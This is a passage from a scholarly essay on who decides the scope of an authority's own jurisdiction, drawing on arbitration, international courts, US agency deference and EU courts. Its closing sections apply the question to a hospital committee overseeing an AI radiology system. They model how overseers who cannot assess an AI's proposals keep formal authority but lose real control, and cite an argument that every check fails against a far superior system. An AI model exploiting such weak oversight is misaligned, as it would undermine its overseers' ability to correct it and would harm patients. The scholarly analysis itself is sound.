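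The court counted this as a fourth level of disagreement, on top of the three in the Kaplans' case. There could be a fifth, since parties can always sign another contract about who interprets the earlier ones. But the levels don't have to go on forever, because at some point a judge asks what the parties agreed to, and her power to ask doesn't come from their contracts. The American approach therefore avoids circularity when a judge examines whether the parties agreed to let the arbitrator decide jurisdiction. It comes closest to failing when she assumes they did because nobody objected in the right words.

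### Are arbitrators paid to say yes?

Arbitrators have a financial reason to find that they have jurisdiction. Suppose one charges $600 an hour and spends 30 hours on the hospital's objection. If she accepts it, the case ends and she has earned $18,000. If she rejects it and the rest of the case takes another 200 hours, she earns a further $120,000.

The Model Law does little about arbitrators' financial interest in longer cases. It doesn't cover how they set their fees. A party can challenge an arbitrator if there are justifiable doubts about her impartiality, and a court can rule on the challenge if the tribunal rejects it. But almost every arbitrator who charges by the hour has the same interest in a longer case, so treating that interest as sufficient grounds for disqualification would disqualify nearly all of them.

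Other incentives push in the opposite direction. An award is of little use to the winner if a court cancels it, so lawyers may avoid arbitrators whose awards get cancelled. A busy arbitrator who declines jurisdiction can also fill the time with other cases. These restraints work best when both parties are companies that expect to arbitrate again. They are weaker in a case like Jackson's, because an employer may need arbitrators for dozens of disputes and an employee usually has only one.

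English court records offer some indirect evidence that arbitrators don't routinely claim cases that aren't theirs. 39 Essex Chambers' *Arbitration Act 1996* (2025) reports that challenges under section 67, on jurisdiction, and section 68, on serious procedural faults, have had a very low success rate. Judges then still decided jurisdiction afresh, with new evidence if necessary, so they would probably have overturned arbitrators more often if arbitrators had routinely exceeded their jurisdiction.

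The evidence isn't conclusive, because many challenges are weak. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Challenges and appeals to arbitral awards* says that losing parties "cannot help themselves", and reports that section 67 challenges rose by 242% in one year. Hopeless challenges could keep the success rate low even if arbitrators often got the close cases wrong. A low rate would be much weaker evidence in American cases with a clear delegation, because judges would leave most mistakes alone.

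Arbitrators' stake in their fees is a good reason not to give them the final decision on their own jurisdiction by default. It is a weaker reason to stop them from ruling first, because a judge with no stake in the fees can correct them. English law provided for this correction most thoroughly before 2025, and still largely does.

### A grant from someone else and a capable reviewer

*Kompetenz-Kompetenz* works in practice because arbitrators get the power to rule on their own jurisdiction from a legislature or the parties, not from themselves. Other people can check the statute or contract that grants it. In the United States, the more power arbitrators claim over their jurisdiction, the more clearly the parties must have granted it.

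It also works because the reviewer can usually judge the question. The English judge in the Dallah case wasn't a French lawyer, but he could question two French lawyers and read the letters between Dallah and the government, so he didn't need to know more French law than the arbitrators in Paris.

He also didn't need to know how to build housing for pilgrims. A judge can often decide whether a dispute belongs to a panel without being able to decide the dispute itself. If three engineers are arbitrating over a cracked bridge, a judge with no engineering knowledge can still read the contract and see whether it covers the bridge, because the parties defined the panel's authority in words rather than by the limits of anyone's skill.

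## How courts, agencies and states settle disputes over scope

An English judge could correct the arbitrators in the Dallah case because English law put him above them, at least in England. Some bodies, such as the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, have no one above them, so two countries that disagree about whether the ICJ may hear their dispute can't ask a higher court.

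The table shows four arrangements for settling disputes over scope.

| Arrangement | Who rules first | Who rules last | If somebody disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court rules on its own jurisdiction without appeal | The court | The same court | The ruling stands, but the court may be unable to enforce it |
| A separate court only allocates cases | The court where the case began | The allocating court | Courts on both sides have to comply |
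| Judges review an expert agency | The agency | The judges | The legislature can change the law |
| Two courts each claim the final say | One court, if the other waits for it | Each says it does | Governments and officials look for a way out |

### A court with no appeal above it

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between countries only if they have consented. They can agree to send it a single case, sign a treaty that refers certain disputes to it, or declare in advance that they accept its jurisdiction over legal disputes with any country that has made the same declaration. If they disagree about whether they have consented, the court decides, under Article 36(6) of its Statute. Its judgment is final. A party can ask the court to revise it only within ten years, and only if a decisive fact emerges that neither the party nor the court knew about at the time of the judgment.

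Guatemala challenged this power in the International Court of Justice's *Nottebohm Case* (1953). It had accepted the court's jurisdiction for five years from January 27, 1947. About six weeks before the five years ended, Liechtenstein sued Guatemala for interning and expelling Friedrich Nottebohm, a businessman whom Liechtenstein claimed as a national, and for seizing his property. Guatemala replied that the court's power over it had expired, and that Article 36(6) didn't allow the judges to rule on that point. It read the article as covering only disagreements over whether a claim was one of the listed kinds of legal dispute, such as one about the meaning of a treaty. It then stayed away from the hearing.

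The judges found nothing in the article to support such a narrow reading. They said that since the *Alabama* arbitration, which settled American claims over a Confederate warship built in Britain, countries had generally recognised an international tribunal's right to rule on its own jurisdiction. They added that the principle had particular force for a permanent court whose powers a treaty had defined in advance. They kept the case because Liechtenstein had filed it in time. Two years later they refused to hear the claim itself because Nottebohm's connection with Liechtenstein was too weak.

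Unlike arbitrators, ICJ judges have no financial reason to find that they have jurisdiction. They receive an annual salary, which can't fall during their term, so they earn nothing extra by keeping a case. If one side stays away, they must still satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction before ruling for the other. They may want their court to matter, but countries that think it claims too much jurisdiction can withdraw their consent to future cases. The United States did this after the court ruled in 1984 that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there. The United States also stopped taking part in the case and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment.

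Some countries have tried to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice while reserving the right to decide which disputes it covers. France once excluded any matter that the French government considered to be within its national jurisdiction. When France sued Norway over unpaid loans, Norway could use the same exclusion against France because such declarations apply reciprocally, and in 1957 the court found that it had no jurisdiction. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht thought the exclusion was invalid because it took away the court's power under Article 36(6) of its Statute to settle disputes about its own jurisdiction.

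### The tribunal that examined its own creation

In 1993, the UN Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) to try people for war crimes. Its first defendant, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court, so the judges had no right to try him. The trial judges thought they could decide whether the alleged crimes fell within the times, places and offences the Council had specified, but not whether the Council had acted lawfully in creating the tribunal.

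The appeal judges disagreed in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They reasoned that jurisdiction is a legitimate power to state the law, as well as the range of matters to which that power applies. A tribunal that was not validly created would have no such power. They also held that *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* is inherent in being a court, so a court's founding document need not mention it and only an express provision could take it away. They would examine the Security Council's decision only to determine whether the tribunal could try Tadić, and they claimed no general power to review the Council.

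The appeals judges then ruled that the Security Council had acted lawfully in creating the tribunal. The UN Charter allows the Council to respond to threats to peace with measures that don't involve armed force. It lists measures such as cutting trade and diplomatic relations, but not setting up courts. The judges ruled that the list was not exhaustive, so the Council could create a tribunal. According to the ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Judges unanimously confirm the Tribunal's jurisdiction* (1995), all five judges agreed on the outcome.

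The ruling naturally invites suspicion, because judges who ruled the other way would have abolished their own court. The reasoning is also circular, because the appeal judges relied on a power that all courts have and so assumed that theirs was a court. Arbitration is less circular, since a legislature can give arbitrators the power to decide whether a contract exists.

The judges' best defence for ruling on their own court's legality is that nobody else was available. As they pointed out, international law has no integrated system of courts in which one court could settle that question for another. If they had refused to consider it, Tadić would have faced trial in a court whose legality no judge had examined. They also decided the question before the trial, so he didn't have to sit through months of evidence first. They published their reasons, which let outsiders criticise the ruling even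 though nobody could overturn it.

### When a country rejects the ruling

Guyana asked the International Court of Justice in 2018 to confirm an 1899 arbitration award that fixed its border with Venezuela. Venezuela calls the award fraudulent and claims the Essequibo region, about two-thirds of Guyana's territory. In December 2020 the court ruled that it had jurisdiction. It found that both countries had consented to this in a 1966 agreement that let the UN secretary-general choose how to settle the dispute. Venezuela says the same agreement calls for negotiation.

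The judges rejected another Venezuelan objection in 2023. Venezuelan voters rejected the court's jurisdiction in a referendum that year, according to Citizen Digital's *Venezuela tells Court it has no jurisdiction in dispute with Guyana*. Venezuela still sent lawyers to the hearings in May 2026, where they asked the judges to decline the case. Hindustan Times' *Guyana urges Venezuela at UN to respect ICJ's ruling on Essequibo region* reports that in September its acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, addressed the UN wearing a brooch shaped like a map of Venezuela that included the Essequibo. On November 20, with the final judgment pending, she again said her country wouldn't accept the court, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (2026).

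Under the Statute, Venezuela's refusal doesn't affect the court's jurisdiction. But the court can't enforce its own judgments and relies on the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Article 36(6) therefore gives the court the final say on its jurisdiction but can't ensure that anyone acts on its decision.

### A court that only allocates cases

France has two systems of courts. The ordinary courts hear criminal cases and disputes between private parties, while the administrative courts hear most complaints against public authorities. Neither system is above the other, so if each had the final say on which cases it could hear, both might claim a case or both might refuse it. A separate court, the Tribunal des conflits, makes the final decision on which system hears a case. Half of its regular judges come from the highest ordinary court and half from the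 highest administrative court.

Suppose a patient sues a public hospital in an ordinary court. That court rules first on whether it can hear her case. The prefect, who represents the national government locally, may think the case belongs in the administrative courts and ask the judge to decline it. If the judge refuses, the prefect can take the question to the Tribunal des conflits, and the patient's case stops until the Tribunal rules. The prefect can't use this procedure to move a case from an administrative court to an ordinary one.

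The patient could have a valid claim but no court to hear it if both court systems declined her case. To prevent this, once one system has definitively declined the case, a court in the other that also wants to decline must refer the question to the Tribunal des conflits.

The allocating court has had problems with impartiality. Its most famous case, in 1873, concerned Agnès Blanco, a child injured by a wagon from a state tobacco factory. The judges split evenly over which courts should hear the claim against the state. The minister of justice, who then presided, broke the tie in favour of the administrative courts, so a member of the government chose which judges would hear a claim against the government. France removed the minister from the court only in 2015, and extra judges from both court systems now join it to break a tie.

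Allocating cases wasn't always enough. A man named Rosay was a passenger in a private car that collided with an army vehicle. An ordinary court found that the car's driver wasn't to blame, and the administrative courts found that the army wasn't either. Each court had stayed within its jurisdiction, but Rosay got nothing. A 1932 law let the Tribunal des conflits decide the claim itself in such cases.

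The main advantage of this device is that the allocating judges normally don't keep the case, so they can't expand their own tribunal's work through their ruling. They may still favour the system they come from, but having equal numbers from each system helps to balance that. The main drawback is that the parties may wait months to learn only where to argue. The device also needs a legislature or constitution that can make both sides obey the allocator, and the ICJ and Venezuela have no comparable authority above them.

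### Expert agencies and generalist judges

The U.S. Congress often puts an agency with specialist staff in charge of a subject, such as fisheries or telecommunications. The agency first decides what the law allows it to do, and people who disagree can go to court. Judges generally know less about the subject than the agency, so American lawyers have argued for decades about how far judges should defer to it.

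From 1984 to 2024, US federal courts followed a rule from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. Judges enforced a law as written if it was clear, but if it was ambiguous, they accepted the agency's reasonable interpretation even if they would have chosen another one. The main justification was that Congress had implicitly left the choice to the agency.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to an agency's own jurisdiction in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013). Congress had required local authorities to act on applications for mobile-phone antennas within a reasonable time. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that this normally meant 90 days for adding equipment to an existing structure and 150 days for other applications. Two Texas cities argued that Congress had never given the FCC the power to interpret that requirement. Six of the nine justices ruled that courts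 should defer to the FCC even on that question.

Justice Scalia, who wrote the main opinion, thought that judges couldn't separate questions about an agency's jurisdiction from other questions about its powers. The cities could make the same complaint by saying that the FCC had no jurisdiction over antenna deadlines, or that it had misapplied its undoubted jurisdiction over telecommunications. A lawyer could reframe almost any dispute this way, so an exception for jurisdiction would let judges decide nearly everything for themselves. Scalia accepted that agencies might try to enlarge their powers, but thought judges should respond by strictly enforcing clear limits in every case.

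Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that a judge has to decide for herself whether Congress gave an agency the power to interpret a provision before deferring to its interpretation. Otherwise, the agency would help establish its own right to deference.

Scalia was right that the word "jurisdiction" doesn't mark a clear line, but Roberts didn't need one, because he was asking whom Congress had chosen to decide. The same court had asked a similar question about the Kaplans' arbitration, where it required clear and unmistakable evidence that the parties had let the arbitrators decide their own jurisdiction. Under *Chevron*, by contrast, an ambiguous law was enough to give that power to an agency. This difference is hard to justify unless agencies deserve more trust than arbitrators.

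The amount of deference seems to have affected how often agencies won. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), studied more than 1,500 agency interpretations that reached federal appeals courts between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and about 39% when judges decided without deferring. Judges may have applied *Chevron* more often when the agency had a good case, so deference probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

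### The end of *Chevron*

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), with Roberts now writing for the majority. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that required the owners of some herring boats to pay for observers to monitor their catch, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The law allowed the agency to require observers but didn't specify that these owners had to pay for them.

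Roberts relied on a 1946 law that tells courts to decide all relevant questions of law. He argued that judges, not agencies, have special skill at resolving ambiguities in statutes. He added that deference was perhaps "least appropriate" when the ambiguity concerned the agency's own power. Judges could still learn from an agency's view, especially if it rested on facts within the agency's expertise. Congress could also expressly give an agency discretion, and judges would then decide the limits of that discretion and check that the agency had used it reasonably.

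Justice Kagan, dissenting, replied that many ambiguities in statutes aren't really legal questions. One of her examples was the word "protein" in a law on biological products. A judge has no obvious advantage over scientists at the Food and Drug Administration in deciding when a chain of amino acids is long or complex enough to count as a protein. She added that agencies, unlike federal judges, are accountable to voters through the president.

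Roberts and Kagan both appealed to competence, but Roberts meant skill at reading laws and Kagan meant knowledge of the subject. Deciding who pays for an observer takes little knowledge of herring, but deciding what counts as a protein takes a good deal of chemistry, even though the answer also determines what the agency can regulate. A single rule for both questions will suit one of them badly. *Loper Bright* leaves judges some room to treat them differently, but judges also decide when to do so.

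Agencies don't always want more power, so their self-interest is a weaker argument for independent review than it first looks. The Environmental Protection Agency once denied that it could regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that it could. The FCC decided in 2015 that it could regulate internet providers roughly as it regulates phone companies, in 2017 that it couldn't, and in 2024 that it could again. These reversals had more to do with which party controlled the White House than with new knowledge about networks. A federal appeals court, citing *Loper Bright*, ruled against the FCC in January 2025. Political interests are still a reason for independent review, but reviewers should question an agency that disclaims power as readily as one that claims it.

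Judges now interpret the law themselves but still give agencies considerable freedom, within the law, to judge facts and practicalities. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court considered an environmental study of a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah. Opponents said the study should have looked more closely at the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Court ruled against them without dissent, and five justices joined an opinion that courts should defer substantially to an agency's choices about how far such a study should extend.

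If the judges misread a law, Congress can amend it. Their rulings on an agency's scope are therefore less final than the ICJ's, though Congress may be too divided to act.

### Two courts that both claim the final say

The European Union has only the powers that its member countries have given it by treaty. When an EU institution exceeds those powers, lawyers call the act *ultra vires*. The EU's Court of Justice says that only it can rule an EU act *ultra vires*, because such a ruling requires interpreting EU law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court replies that the treaties bind Germany only because the German parliament approved them under the country's constitution. It therefore claims the right to check whether an EU act falls within what the parliament approved.

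Each argument works if one starts from that court's own founding text. Neither court has a superior that could decide which text comes first.

The German court stated its claim in its 1993 ruling on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU. The court allowed Germany to ratify the treaty but warned that EU acts outside the agreed powers wouldn't be binding in Germany. Taken literally, that warning could have let the court second-guess any EU decision.

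In its 2010 *Honeywell* ruling, the German court set a much higher threshold. German law had made it easy to hire people aged 52 or over on temporary contracts, and the Court of Justice had ruled in an earlier case that this was age discrimination. A German labour court applied that ruling against Honeywell, a maker of brake linings, which complained that the Court of Justice had gone beyond its powers. The constitutional court laid down these conditions for agreeing with such a complaint:

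- The Court of Justice must first have had a chance to rule on the matter.
- The breach of the EU's powers must be manifest, meaning obvious.
- It must also shift power significantly from the member countries to the EU.

The German judges added that the Court of Justice was entitled to make some errors, and Honeywell lost. In effect, they let the Court of Justice decide first and reserved the right to make the final decision themselves, which they would use only in extreme cases.

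On May 5, 2020, Germany's constitutional court ruled by seven votes to one that the EU's Court of Justice had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, in approving the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The bank had bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds since 2015 to raise inflation. German critics argued that this was economic policy, which the member countries had largely kept for themselves. The constitutional court had asked the Court of Justice about the purchases in 2017, and it approved them the following year. In the majority's view, the Court of Justice had not properly checked whether the bank had weighed its monetary aims against side effects such as losses for savers and higher property prices. The German court gave the country's central bank three months to stop buying bonds under the programme unless the European Central Bank showed that the purchases were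 proportionate.

The two courts never agreed, but officials settled the immediate dispute. The European Central Bank gave the German authorities documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July 2020, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the constitutional court rejected a request to order further steps. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened legal proceedings against Germany over the ruling, but dropped them that December after the German government affirmed that EU law takes priority and promised to do what it could to prevent a repeat. The government can't tell German judges how to rule, however, and they haven't renounced their claim. They applied the *Honeywell* test again in 2022, when they allowed Germany to take part in the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

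### The 2025 judgment on Poland

In two 2021 rulings, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared that the EU's Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in cases about the independence of Polish judges. The European Commission sued Poland, and on December 18, 2025, the Court of Justice upheld the whole complaint (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). It held that national courts cannot "unilaterally determine the scope and limits" of the EU's powers. National courts that have doubts can ask the Court of Justice for a ruling, which is final.

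According to *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (Wahl, 2026), national constitutional courts can't avoid this by appealing to their country's constitutional identity or by reviewing whether an EU act exceeds the EU's powers (*ultra vires*). On this view, the German court's exception for manifest breaches is also unlawful, no matter how rarely the court uses it.

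The Court of Justice also found that the Polish tribunal wasn't an independent and impartial court. In 2015 a newly elected Polish parliament had appointed three judges to seats that the previous parliament had already filled. The appointment of the tribunal's president a year later also involved serious irregularities. The German court had faced no such finding. Poland is therefore a poor test of what would happen if a respected national court and the Court of Justice both refused to give way.

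A former Polish prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) reports the fuller objection that the Court of Justice made itself the final authority on matters countries had never transferred to the EU.

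The objection is right about the circularity, because the Court of Justice was deciding whether it had exceeded its own powers. But the Polish tribunal wasn't neutral either. In one ruling, it denied that ordinary Polish courts could examine whether judges had been lawfully appointed, while its own membership was in dispute. A rule that no court may judge its own scope would have disqualified both. If Poland doesn't comply, the Commission can return to the Court of Justice and ask for fines, which gives the EU's claim more practical force than the ICJ's claim over Venezuela.

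### When is an error obvious?

Several of these judges looked for obvious errors. The ICTY's appeal judges said the Security Council's wide discretion left them little room to review its decisions, but they kept some power to do so, particularly where a decision might manifestly contradict the UN's basic purposes. The German court requires a manifest breach, and French courts use a similar test when arbitrators have not yet ruled on their own jurisdiction.

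In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz explains why such a test might be useful by distinguishing clear mistakes from great ones. Suppose someone adds up 30 prices, of which 29 are in whole dollars and one ends in 50 cents. Anyone can see that a whole-dollar total is wrong without adding up the list, even if it is off by only 50 cents. But a total that ends in 50 cents could be off by thousands of dollars, and nobody would know without redoing the sum. Raz thinks an authority's directives might fail to bind when the mistake is clear, because people can find clear mistakes without repeating the reasoning the authority was supposed to do for them.

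A manifest-error test lets reviewers who know less than the expert catch some errors, but they will let through serious ones that aren't obvious.

People can also disagree about what is obvious. The Court of Justice saw no breach in the bond purchases and one of the eight German judges dissented, so it is hard to call the breach manifest in the ordinary sense. The majority's best reply is that it was checking whether the central bank had given its reasons, not judging monetary policy. A judge doesn't need to know how large the harm to savers was to see that a central bank hasn't explained how it weighed that harm. This would also explain why documents were enough to end the dispute. But a reviewer who checks only whether reasons were given can accept bad reasons if they are well written.

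### Does jurisdiction end where better judgement ends?

In these disputes, judges mostly tried to work out what powers a treaty, law or contract had given somebody. Grant (2017) takes a more philosophical approach in *Reason and Authority in Administrative Law*, arguing that a public body's jurisdiction is the scope of its legitimate authority, understood in terms of Raz's service conception. Within that scope, he says, the body's decision replaces the judge's own view of the merits, and the judge shouldn't even ask whether the decision was reasonable.

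In one of Grant's cases, the director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into possible bribery in arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2006, after Saudi representatives threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. A lower court ruled that he had given in too readily, but the country's highest court upheld his decision in 2008. On Grant's theory, the judges had to decide whether weighing that threat was within the director's legitimate authority. If it was, they were not entitled to weigh it again or to ask whether he had weighed it reasonably.

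This gives judges a principled reason to defer to decisions they would have made differently. It also explains why jurisdiction should have limits, since a body may decide some matters well and others badly.

The theory is harder to apply, because if jurisdiction depends on who judges better, a court has to compare the director's judgement with its own, and the regress returns. Reading the law that created his office is much easier. Grant could answer that the wording of a law is good evidence of legitimate authority, because legislatures often assign tasks to people who are suited to them. But they also assign tasks for political reasons, or by accident. When a law gives a task to someone less skilled at it, people need to know whether the wording or the skill prevails, and the wording has the advantage that both sides can read it.

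Some final rulings are also valuable even if the court that makes them is no wiser than the courts it directs. Much of the benefit of the French allocating court's rulings, for example, comes from everyone following the same answer. Raz's theory can accommodate this, since people often act better when an authority coordinates them. The theory fits Tadić's case less well, because it is hard to argue that accepting the tribunal's power to rule on its own creation would help him better follow the reasons that applied to him.

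Grant's rejection of reasonableness review raises another problem. Suppose a health authority has the power to decide which treatments to fund, and it refuses a heart operation to everyone whose surname begins with M. If judges can't ask whether that is reasonable, they must either let the refusal stand or hold that it was outside the authority's jurisdiction. The second option gets the right result, but it makes the boundary of jurisdiction depend on how bad the decision was, so judges would still be reviewing decisions for reasonableness.

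*Administrative Jurisdiction* (Ryu, 2023) avoids this choice by defining jurisdiction as the extent of a power and arguing that exceeding it is only one way a decision can be unlawful. McDonald (2019) argues similarly that Australian lawyers should resist letting the idea of jurisdictional error take over the whole subject. On Ryu's approach, a judge who knows nothing about heart surgery could strike down the surname rule while accepting that the authority has the power to decide which operations to fund.

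## Why the last word might belong to the less competent

A judge who knows nothing about heart surgery can still have the right to rule on it, because the law gives her that right. The regress that troubled the hospital's safety committee does not account for this kind of right. It shows at most that the committee may struggle to find out where the AI system's skill ends. The conclusion that its members have no right to set the system's limits also requires the premise that nobody may set a boundary unless they are competent to find the right place for it.

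Without that premise, the regress stops. The committee's right to decide can come from the hospital's governing board, the board's from a health law, and the law's from an elected legislature. Nobody in that chain has to know how to read a scan. Philosophers disagree about what makes a legislature legitimate, but nobody thinks it depends on skill at radiology.

### Being right and being in charge

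In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that people should rule because they know best. He asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), he wrote that the inference lacks a principle tying expertise to authority. He argues that even a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is right that the patient needs the operation.

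Consent can't justify most governments, because most people never agreed to theirs. Estlund requires instead that the case for giving someone power be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He excludes the views of the crazy and the vicious but includes many that are mistaken. Suppose one religion is true and its leaders know what God wants. People who sincerely doubt this would still have a fair complaint if those leaders ruled them. A patient who doubts that the hospital's system reads abdominal scans well might have a similar complaint, even if she is wrong. But a long public record of checked results would make her doubt harder to call reasonable. Estlund's argument is more persuasive for moral and political expertise, because people can't agree on who has it.

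Knowledge still matters in his theory. If only fairness counted, a coin toss would do as well as an election and cost less. He uses the jury as his model. A jailer must not free a prisoner because he privately thinks the verdict was wrong, even if he is right, and the verdict binds him partly because trials tend to convict the guilty. So a body with the last word can be less accurate than the best expert, but it has to do better than chance. A committee that decided each proposal by coin toss would not meet this requirement, even if the hospital had appointed it properly.

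Himma (2007) raises another objection, directly against Raz, in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*. Himma imagines an adviser who is never wrong about morality and always tells people to do what it requires. They should do as the adviser says, but only because morality already required it. Disobeying the adviser isn't a further wrong, and infallibility doesn't give the adviser a right to punish anyone. In Himma's comparison, if somebody else's child steals from you, the child has wronged you, but punishment is normally up to the parents.

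He then invents two countries. Coercia's officials never make mistakes about what people have reason to do, but they despise the citizens as an inferior race and ignore them. Consentia's elected officials judge no better than anyone else, but they listen to the citizens, who can remove them. Raz's normal justification thesis seems to make Coercia legitimate and offers no support for Consentia. Himma thinks this is the wrong result.

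The example is loaded, because the racism would put most people off Coercia however well it was run. A fairer comparison with AI would be a Coercia whose officials respected everybody but let nobody question or remove them. Himma would presumably reject that too, since he thinks a legitimate regime needs some way of dealing with citizens' grievances, but the intuition against it is weaker.

Like Lange, Himma thinks people should usually give an expert's judgement great weight without treating it as binding. He allows exceptions where the gap in ability is so wide that second-guessing the expert would do more harm than good. Those exceptions may become more common as AI systems improve. Such improvement doesn't weaken his argument about the adviser in the same way, because that argument already assumes an adviser who never errs.

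Competence seems to be enough for some kinds of authority. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz (2003) says he doesn't care how his doctor or guitar teacher became an expert, as long as the instructions work. But people do care how governments reach decisions, because taking part means being treated as equals and having a say in arrangements that shape their lives. He concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right."

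Raz's defenders could answer that his thesis already covers this, because people who have reason to follow a fair procedure act better on their reasons by following it. Hershovitz replies that the thesis would then fit whatever theory of legitimacy turned out to be true, so it would no longer be a theory of its own. Raz does accept that participation is valuable enough to excuse some worse decisions, so he and Hershovitz disagree partly about how much worse those decisions can be.

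Reading a chest film is like teaching the guitar in that an AI system could earn authority over it through good results. Deciding which readings no person will review is closer to politics, because the decision also binds patients who disagree with it. A hospital can therefore consistently tell its radiologists to follow the system on chest films while refusing to let the system decide the limits of its own authority.

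Raz's independence condition supports the same conclusion. He thinks, for instance, that a government shouldn't choose people's careers, even for those who would choose worse themselves. How much of one's life to hand over to a better judge looks like another choice people should make for themselves. But the condition protects a person's choices about her own life, and the committee is deciding about other people's scans, so its members can't appeal to their own autonomy and need a mandate from the patients or the public.

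### The people a bad boundary harms

Say the hospital takes 10,000 chest CTs a year. Its radiologists miss serious disease in 300 of the patients, and the system would miss it in 200. The committee can't tell which is better and leaves the radiologists in charge, so the hospital misses 100 more diagnoses a year than it would with the system in charge. Some of those patients might have chosen the system if asked, and for them a rule meant to respect patients would have overridden their wishes and damaged their health.

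The economist Bryan Caplan makes this kind of argument against Estlund in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He points out that majorities boss people around too, so a panel of economists that stopped voters from imposing a tariff would be protecting consumers from the majority. He also thinks that if it is arrogant to boss others around because one knows better, it is more arrogant to do so without knowing better.

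In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund answers that bosses can be legitimate, but that knowing best isn't enough to make someone a legitimate boss. Caplan wasn't convinced, and says in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is at least a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

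*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* looks for a way around Estlund's test. It argues that reasonable people might object to giving experts more power but not to giving the ignorant less. On this view, the hospital wouldn't promote its statistician but would remove committee members who failed a basic test on medical evidence. The distinction seems thin, because if three of the five members lose their votes, the other two make every decision.

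Still, the committee's good standing doesn't cancel the harm. Hershovitz concedes that a fair procedure that kept producing disasters might undermine the values that made it worth having. But the harm doesn't show that the system should have the last word. At this hospital, the same people who can't read the scans would have to decide to give it that power.

### Formal and real authority

A committee with the last word may have very little control. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only he does, she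 accepts his recommendation, because some of the projects are disastrous and the two of them want similar enough things. He therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*.

With *E* at 10% and *e* at 90%, the subordinate effectively decides 81% of the time, although the boss could overrule him every time. If she studied the projects harder, she would overrule him more often, and he would have less reason to look for good ones. That loss of motivation probably matters less when the subordinate is an AI, and the bigger worry there is how low *E* can fall.

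Suppose the hospital's system makes 100 proposals a year, each to handle another kind of case without review. Ninety would help patients and ten would harm them. If each good proposal does 1 unit of good and each harmful one does 5 units of harm, the overseer should reject a proposal only when its chance of being harmful is above one in six.

An overseer who can't tell the proposals apart sees a one-in-ten chance of harm in each. She approves all 100, for a net benefit of 90 − 50 = 40, whereas rejecting them all would give zero. A little skill may not change her decisions. If she doubts three of the harmful proposals and 18 of the good ones, only one in seven of the doubtful proposals is harmful, so she does best to approve those too. If, with more skill, she doubted six of the harmful proposals and the same 18 good ones, a quarter of the doubtful ones would be harmful. She would then reject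 all 24, and the net benefit would rise to 72 − 20 = 52.

The first two overseers have formal authority over every proposal but no real authority, even though neither is lazy and both are following their best policy. If an update raises the number of harmful proposals to 20 in 100, approving everything does net harm (80 − 100 = −20). But the proposals look the same as before, so the overseer will keep approving them until somebody counts the injured patients. She can then refuse every proposal, which takes no skill in radiology.

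### Does governing require comparable minds?

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that the problem extends beyond approvals. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) says theories of governance assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls wanted citizens to be able to follow the reasons for political decisions. Philip Pettit holds that people are dominated if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it, so they need to be able to contest that power. Raz's theory requires people to be able to judge an authority's record. A system far beyond human understanding would make all three requirements hard to meet.

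Rost asks six questions about any such system: whether its power is legitimate, whether it is accountable, whether people can correct it, whether it dominates them, whether its scope stays limited, and whether the institutions around it would survive its failure. He applies one question to each of six existing arrangements, then all six to an imagined superintelligent system with a limited constitutional mandate. The imagined system fails four of them for reasons that better engineering wouldn't remove. Rost thinks better institutions might deal with two of the failures, its expanding scope and the dependence on a single system, but that the other two, legitimacy and domination, need new theory.

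Rost's most useful comparison is with central banks. Central bankers usually know more about monetary policy than the legislators who supervise them. But even if a bank is secretive about its reasoning, its leaders still have to testify, and legislators can replace them if the testimony is bad. One check can fail while the others work. He argues that with a radically superior system the checks would fail together, because each relies on overseers who can judge the system's performance.

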